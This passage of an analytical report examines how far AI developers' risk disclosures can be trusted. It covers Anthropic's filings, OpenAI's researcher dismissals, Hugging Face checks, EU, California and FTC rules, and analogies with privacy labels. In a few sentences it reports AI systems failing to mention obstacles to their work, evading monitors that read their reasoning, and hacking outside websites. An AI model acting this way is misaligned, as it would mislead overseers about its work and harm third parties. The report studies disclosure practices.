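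Mowshowitz points out that nobody seems to have strictly defined the risk labels "very low", "low" and "medium". Two people could choose different labels for the same chance of a catastrophe, or the same label for chances that differ by a factor of ten.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Under US law, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in such a filing, so a company has more to lose from a misstatement there than in a blog post. Readers can compare the filing's statements about faster research with those in Anthropic's safety reports.

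| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic said about the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Significant, but not yet a factor of 2 |
| August | Private risk report | Probably just below 2, plausibly above it |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Early November | Securities filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | Amended filing | It had met the threshold |

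The Opus 5.5 figure comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which also cites a Haiku model's system card with an estimate of about 1.7. Recent internal models account for the difference between that figure and METR's 1.9, so someone who followed only Anthropic's released models could have missed part of the acceleration.

All these documents say that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They differ on whether the company had reached the threshold, and the filings are closer to the private August report than to the public one. That similarity doesn't establish that the threat of lawsuits made Anthropic more candid.

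The timing allows other explanations. More than two months passed between the August report and the early November filing, and Anthropic's models improved in that time. METR then published its assessment on 5 November, five days before the amended filing. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or may have found "not yet" hard to defend after METR publicly disagreed.

The basis for the claim had also changed. In the amended filing, Anthropic based its conclusion that it had met the threshold on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The August sentence described the speed-up at the time, but the policy also counts expected progress, so both statements could be true.

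Securities filings have biases of their own. Companies tend to list every risk they can, so that investors who lose money can't say they weren't warned. But filings can also leave risks out, as Allmendinger and colleagues found when they compared them with AI incidents. This particular warning is also good advertising, since investors in an AI company may welcome the news that its products are improving twice as fast.

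The figures in a filing are probably more reliable than its tone. According to an October 2026 report by Infobae, Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company's staff contributed in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a September post, Anthropic had estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision. The two percentages are compatible because writing code is only part of research.

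The figures could still give readers very different impressions. Anthropic's engineers produced 45 times as much code, its staff felt 12 times faster, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast. A company could truthfully quote the first number to impress investors or the last to reassure the public.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A company's reports don't show how much its staff agree with them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

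The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers could have broken a rule about confidential information while raising a legitimate concern, and OpenAI could have enforced that rule more strictly because it disliked what they were doing. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the messages and the policies.

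The dispute is evidence that people who worked on safety at OpenAI disagreed with the company about safety, and perhaps about how much an outside evaluator should know. Neither side's public account, as the Associated Press reports it, depends on a particular statement in a system card, so the dispute isn't evidence that any such statement was false.

The dismissals could nonetheless affect later cards. Companies depend on their staff to notice problems and argue for including them in the cards. OpenAI's gpt-oss card listed recommendations that the company had not adopted, which showed readers some of the disagreement behind its conclusions. If researchers become afraid to object, future cards could look more unanimous without the models being any safer.

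### Does publishing bad results show candour?

Companies do publish results that make them look worse. OpenAI disclosed that in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and a related model more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Its system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings weaken OpenAI's other safety results, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

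In November 2026, OpenAI also published error rates in its card for a child-safety classifier. Such figures are useful because a classifier with a high detection rate can still flag far more harmless messages than harmful ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 out of a million messages are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would find 90 harmful messages and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. A website operator would need to know both rates before deciding whether to block flagged messages automatically or send them to a person.

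Anthropic's August report disclosed a more embarrassing problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it retrospectively raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. The February rating of "very low" was therefore probably sincere but based on a false belief about the company's own safeguards. METR could have missed this error even if it had compared every public sentence with its private counterpart.

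The August report also describes a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring, and another in which Anthropic directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

Publishing bad news can also help a company's image. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but became grateful for them, and he came away from this one with a moderately better opinion, partly because Anthropic had disclosed so many mistakes. A company also tells customers that it makes powerful models when it says that its unreleased model is too capable to sell, or that its new model can evade a monitor.

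This objection is much stronger against some disclosures than others. Customers don't choose a model because its developer left a bioweapon filter off for eleven months, and missing a file in a workplace task makes an assistant look unreliable rather than brilliant. Such admissions are good evidence that the problems exist, even if the company hoped they would earn trust.

They are much weaker evidence that the company has disclosed everything important. A company could admit several moderate failures to make readers less likely to suspect a serious one. Mowshowitz's favourable view of the August report depended on Anthropic "not silently omitting the worst of it".

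## Do platform rules and laws make risk statements more reliable?

Platform rules and laws make almost no difference to the reliability of risk statements for most uploads. Hugging Face scans files for malware and can confirm some test scores, but it doesn't require a risk section or check whether one is true. The EU and California require developers of the largest models to document their risks, but almost no models on Hugging Face are large enough to be covered. Consumer-protection law can punish a company for a false statement, even a voluntary one. Evidence from app stores and company filings suggests that requiring every uploader to write about risk would produce many more statements, but many would be wrong or too general to be useful.

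### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face tells uploaders that a card "should describe" a model's limitations, biases and ethical considerations, but cards are voluntary. Its release checklist now suggests installing a tool that lets a coding agent "handle the upload, model card, and metadata", so a developer may never read the card.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a scanner examines every file in a repository, including the card. Hugging Face runs two other scans, one for malicious code in pickle files (a Python format that can run code when someone opens it) and one for leaked passwords and keys. These scans protect people's computers and accounts, but they would not detect a false statement in a card, such as a claim that a model is safe for children.

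Cards uploaded through Hugging Face's Python library must also pass a validation step, according to the *Hub Python Library documentation*. Whatever that step covers, it hasn't kept empty risk sections off the hub, since Rao and colleagues found almost 53,000 cards with the default template unchanged.

Hugging Face does more to check test scores. Its *Evaluation Results* describes a system, still a work in progress in March 2026, in which a score can carry a "verified" badge if the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with a standard testing program. This would prevent a developer from inventing a score, but not from testing selectively. The badge is also optional, and the example benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, not harm.

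"Verified" can mean much less on other sites. Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark* offers a similar mark to organisations that submit results from their own Hugging Face accounts. This mark confirms who sent the results but not whether they are right, so it would be a mistake to trust both marks equally.

On Hugging Face, anyone can propose a score for someone else's model, and the score appears on the model's page with a "community" label. This could reveal bad results, but the platform's *Community Evals* explains that the model's author can close the proposal and hide the result.

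### Enforcing bans on harmful content

Hugging Face forbids some content, including sexual images of people who haven't consented. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, users can report a repository for ethical or legal reasons, which opens a public discussion. The company says it removes models that break its policies, but *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, notes reports of models that can produce non-consensual sexual material.

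In July 2026, US Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about these failures in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). Hassan cited tests by the watchdog AI Forensics on Spaces, the apps that users host on the platform. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing apps readily undressed a woman in a photograph. In a separate review of nearly 500 apps, only 3% showed evidence of checking their output. Hugging Face reportedly replied that it had no technical way to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform.

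The letter is about apps rather than model cards, but a platform that struggles to enforce a ban on sexual deepfakes is unlikely to check whether millions of cards describe their models' risks correctly.

AI Forensics also set up its own image-editing apps. It did not advertise them as sexual, but 73% of the requests they received were sexual, and nearly 7% of those involved a minor. A developer could sincerely list "photo editing" as the intended use and still have good reason to expect this misuse.

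Stricter rules on one hub can lead users to move models to another. Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Users then copied the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

### What the EU and California require

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to write technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers give regulators the technical documentation on request, so they can comply without putting any of it in a public model card.

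Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if they also publish the weights and basic information about the model. The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and similar steps). Providers of those models must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers, including for giving it misleading information.

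California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 operations. Developers whose models exceed it must publish a report on each new model with its intended uses and any restrictions. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and may do so in a model card or system card. The Act allows redactions to protect trade secrets or security, but developers must explain them as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

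The California Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the large developers. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest error wouldn't normally count as a violation. Catastrophic risk covers only certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a false claim that a model has no racial bias would not break this rule.

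### Uploads that neither law covers

A common estimate of the computing power used to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations (6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12)), which is about a fourteenth of the EU threshold for systemic risk and less than a hundredth of California's.

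Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training. Someone who trained Llama 3.1 8B on another 100 million tokens would use about 4.8 × 10^18 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original amount. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a person who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. Quantised copies and merges involve little or no training, so they also fall well below that threshold.

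| Upload | Training operations | EU rules for general-purpose models | California Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| martin-ha's toxic-comment-model | Very few | Don't apply, because it does one task | Doesn't apply |
| Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10^18 extra | Don't apply to the person who fine-tuned it | Doesn't apply |
| Hypothetical open-source model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^24 | Copyright policy and training-data summary | Doesn't apply |
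| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | All duties, by August 2027 because it is an older model | Doesn't apply |
| Hypothetical new model | 2 × 10^26 | All duties | Applies |

The first two rows represent most of the hub. The person who uploaded the toxicity classifier has no duty under either set of rules to write a card, though a company that built it into a product might have other duties under European law. The third row is more surprising, because a model of that size could be among the most capable on the hub, yet its developer wouldn't have to publish anything about its risks.

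### When a voluntary statement becomes evidence

US consumer-protection law has no computing threshold. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, whether or not a law required the company to say anything. According to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), the FTC considers a statement or omission deceptive if it matters to consumers and is likely to mislead a reasonable one. The FTC also requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it, so a later test can't supply that basis.

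The FTC has already brought cases over the kinds of claim that appear in model cards. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sold face recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of gender and racial bias. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the detector scored 53% in an independent test on general text. The FTC said the detector's training made it suitable only for academic writing. Both companies settled. A company can therefore face legal trouble if it takes an accuracy figure that is fair for one kind of text and uses it to sell the model for another.

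The FTC has been investigating the largest AI companies since the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported the agency's confirmation on 30 September, after the companies disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside websites.

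On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

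None of this is a finding that either company broke the law, and the FTC hasn't announced that it is examining any particular system card. Brinsa, who works for a consultancy, reports that the FTC plans to ask METR for information. Brinsa expects the agency to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew internally. That comparison could go much further than METR's, which depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

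Hobbyists face far less risk of enforcement. A student's free model probably doesn't count as a commercial practice, and the FTC is unlikely to investigate whether it does.

### How liability could make warnings vaguer

Suppose a company tests a medical model and finds that it recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 100 answers. The company could write any of these sentences in the card:

- "This model is safe for medical use."
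- "This model may make mistakes."
- "This model recommended a dangerous dose in 1% of our tests."

Liability clearly discourages the first sentence, which is false. The third is the most useful to a doctor, but it would also help an injured patient prove that the company knew about the danger. A cautious lawyer might well prefer the second, because it is true, reveals almost nothing and gives the company something to cite in court.

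A vague warning doesn't always protect a company legally. A court could find "may make mistakes" misleading if the company already knew how often and how badly the model failed. A patient might also find it harder to blame the company if their doctor had read a specific warning. Whether legal risk pushes companies more toward vague or specific warnings probably varies between companies, and nobody seems to have measured this for model cards.

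California's good-faith exception protects developers who make honest mistakes about risk, but not those who correctly identify a risk and are afraid to disclose it. Legislators could partly solve this by limiting the use of voluntarily published test results as evidence against the developer. But a company could then protect itself from lawsuits by publishing a damaging result in an obscure document.

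### What happened with app privacy labels

Since December 2020, Apple has required app developers to fill in a privacy label that lists the data their app collects. Model cards are not compulsory, but like the labels, they are the developer's own account. Apple warned users that it had not verified the information in the labels.

Many of the labels were wrong. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues examined 1,759 iPhone apps. About 22% were labeled as collecting no data, but about 80% of those contained at least one tracking library, and more than two-thirds contacted a known tracking company's server as soon as someone opened them. Apple's rules may have allowed some of this, because their definition of collecting data has exceptions.

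For *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Simon Koch and colleagues opened 1,687 apps without interacting with them and recorded what data the apps sent. At least 276 (16%) sent data that their privacy labels didn't declare. The true share was probably higher, since most apps send more data when someone uses them.

Developers may fill in privacy labels wrongly without meaning to deceive anyone. Tianshi Li and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels and found that they misunderstood Apple's definitions and didn't always know what data the third-party code in their apps collected. Some declared too little and others too much. Someone who fine-tunes a model is in a similar position, because most of the model's behaviour comes from a parent model that somebody else trained.

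Apple's experience suggests that compulsory disclosure gets developers to provide answers but doesn't reliably make those answers true. A compulsory risk section in a model card would probably be less accurate than Apple's privacy labels, because its claims are harder to check. A researcher can find out in minutes whether an app sends a phone's location to a server, but testing whether a model is "unlikely to cause harm" could take months, and people could still disagree about the answer.

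### What happened with risk factors in company filings

US companies have had to list their main risks in annual reports since 2005. Before that, many did so voluntarily. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard compared the two periods in *Carrot or Stick?*. When disclosure was voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, updated the wording more often and used more readable language. After the rule took effect, companies at lower risk of being sued improved and the gap narrowed.

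This is the best evidence here for compulsory disclosure. The companies that improved had less reason to fear a lawsuit, as do most uploaders. But listed companies employ lawyers, answer to a regulator that reads their filings and can be sued by shareholders. None of this applies to someone who uploads a fine-tune in their spare time, so compulsory disclosure might not have the same effect on a model hub.

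Specific disclosures were also more useful. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) measured how often companies' risk factors contained names, places, dates and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to filings with more specific risk factors, and analysts could assess the companies' risks better. The measure is crude, since a company can name many places without explaining what might go wrong there. Still, the result suggests that investors learned from the details.

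But the law may encourage boilerplate. Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu (2021) found that courts and regulators were less likely to judge risk factors inadequate when they were long and full of standard wording. If the same were true of model cards, a company's safest choice would be to list many harms that any model might cause. Allmendinger and colleagues found that long filings can still leave out what matters.

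If Hugging Face blocked uploads with an empty risk section, training software would probably start inserting a stock sentence that passes the check within days. The share of cards naming a risk could rise from 2% to nearly 100% without developers knowing any more than they do now. Readers would be slightly worse off, because "More Information Needed" at least shows that nobody filled in the section.

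### A safety card, a use policy and a licence

Chae and colleagues propose three linked documents for open-weight models, each meant to solve a different problem.

The first is a safety card, which would focus on where a model came from, including any models that supplied its training data or feedback, and on how it behaved in realistic attempts at misuse. This would address vague warnings and undisclosed parent models. Some of the answers could also be checked by comparing weights to confirm a declared parent.

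The second is a standard acceptable use policy, which would make it easier to see what developers forbid. Current policies may not bind anyone. US courts are generally reluctant to enforce terms that a website only links to, unless users knew or should have known about them. Many policies also conflict with the model's licence. Apache 2.0, for example, grants broad rights to use the work, and a separate policy page can do little to restrict them.

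Chae and colleagues propose solving this with a third document, a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models. It would attach the use policy and cover training data, prompts and the use of outputs to train other models. It would also replace the usual copyright notice with the model card, making the card more likely to stay with the model when people pass it on. Fewer warnings could then be lost between a parent model and its derivatives.

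The licence is the weakest of the three. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that copyright may not protect model weights. The licence would then have to work mainly as a contract, which generally binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who got a copy of the weights from another website might never have agreed. In Europe, a developer who added broad restrictions could also lose the open-source exemption and take on more paperwork.

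Chae and colleagues argue that selective disclosure would be harder if a developer's model card, policy and licence had to be consistent. This requirement would expose careless contradictions, but a dishonest developer could still leave the same risk out of all three.

### Audits and structured formats

Outside audits address honesty more directly, because an auditor can run the model and compare the results with the card. They are expensive, so a hub could check only a small sample. Random checks would discourage a false claim only if

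chance of detection × cost of being caught > benefit of the claim

An AI company would lose customers and face regulators if an auditor found false risk statements in its model card. Even frequent audits might have little effect on hobbyists with anonymous accounts, who could quickly delete the model and open another account. Hugging Face could get more from auditing the few hundred most downloaded models, whose developers usually have a reputation to protect.

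A structured risk format would fix a different problem, which is that readers can't tell whether an empty section means "no risk found" or "never looked". For each type of harm, the uploader could choose from a short list:

- Not considered
- Considered but not tested
- Tested, with a link to the results
- Same as the parent model, with a link to its card

Each answer would include a date and the version of the weights, so readers could see when it was outdated. Uploaders could still lie, and many would choose the first option, "not considered". But that answer would show that the developer hadn't considered the risks, which a blank section doesn't. Someone who quantises another person's model could choose the fourth option in seconds, and readers would know whose assessment they were reading.

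### Can small uploaders afford it?

The objection about cost is strong if the rules cover every model. Liang and colleagues needed 40 minutes per card. At that rate, documenting the hub's 2.96 million models would take about 2 million hours, much of it spent on models nobody has downloaded. Documenting only the 97,940 models that Erfan and colleagues found with more than 100 downloads would take about 65,000 hours. Neither figure includes safety tests, which could cost far more than the writing.

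Chae and colleagues accept that long forms can crowd out useful information and suggest asking more of developers whose models are more capable. They also argue that people who download models are more technically skilled than ordinary consumers, so disclosure should work better for them than nutrition labels or privacy notices do for the public. This argument is only partly convincing, because app developers are technically skilled too, and many of them couldn't fill in Apple's form correctly.

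Scaling the duties by computing power would also miss some of the clearest harms. The models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, which generate likenesses of real people, take so little computing power to train that they would fall far below any threshold in European or Californian law. A hub could instead ask for more information when a model becomes popular, or when it generates realistic images or voices of people. Someone uploading a face generator would then have to explain how they expected people to misuse it, while a student uploading a film-review classifier would need only a few clicks.
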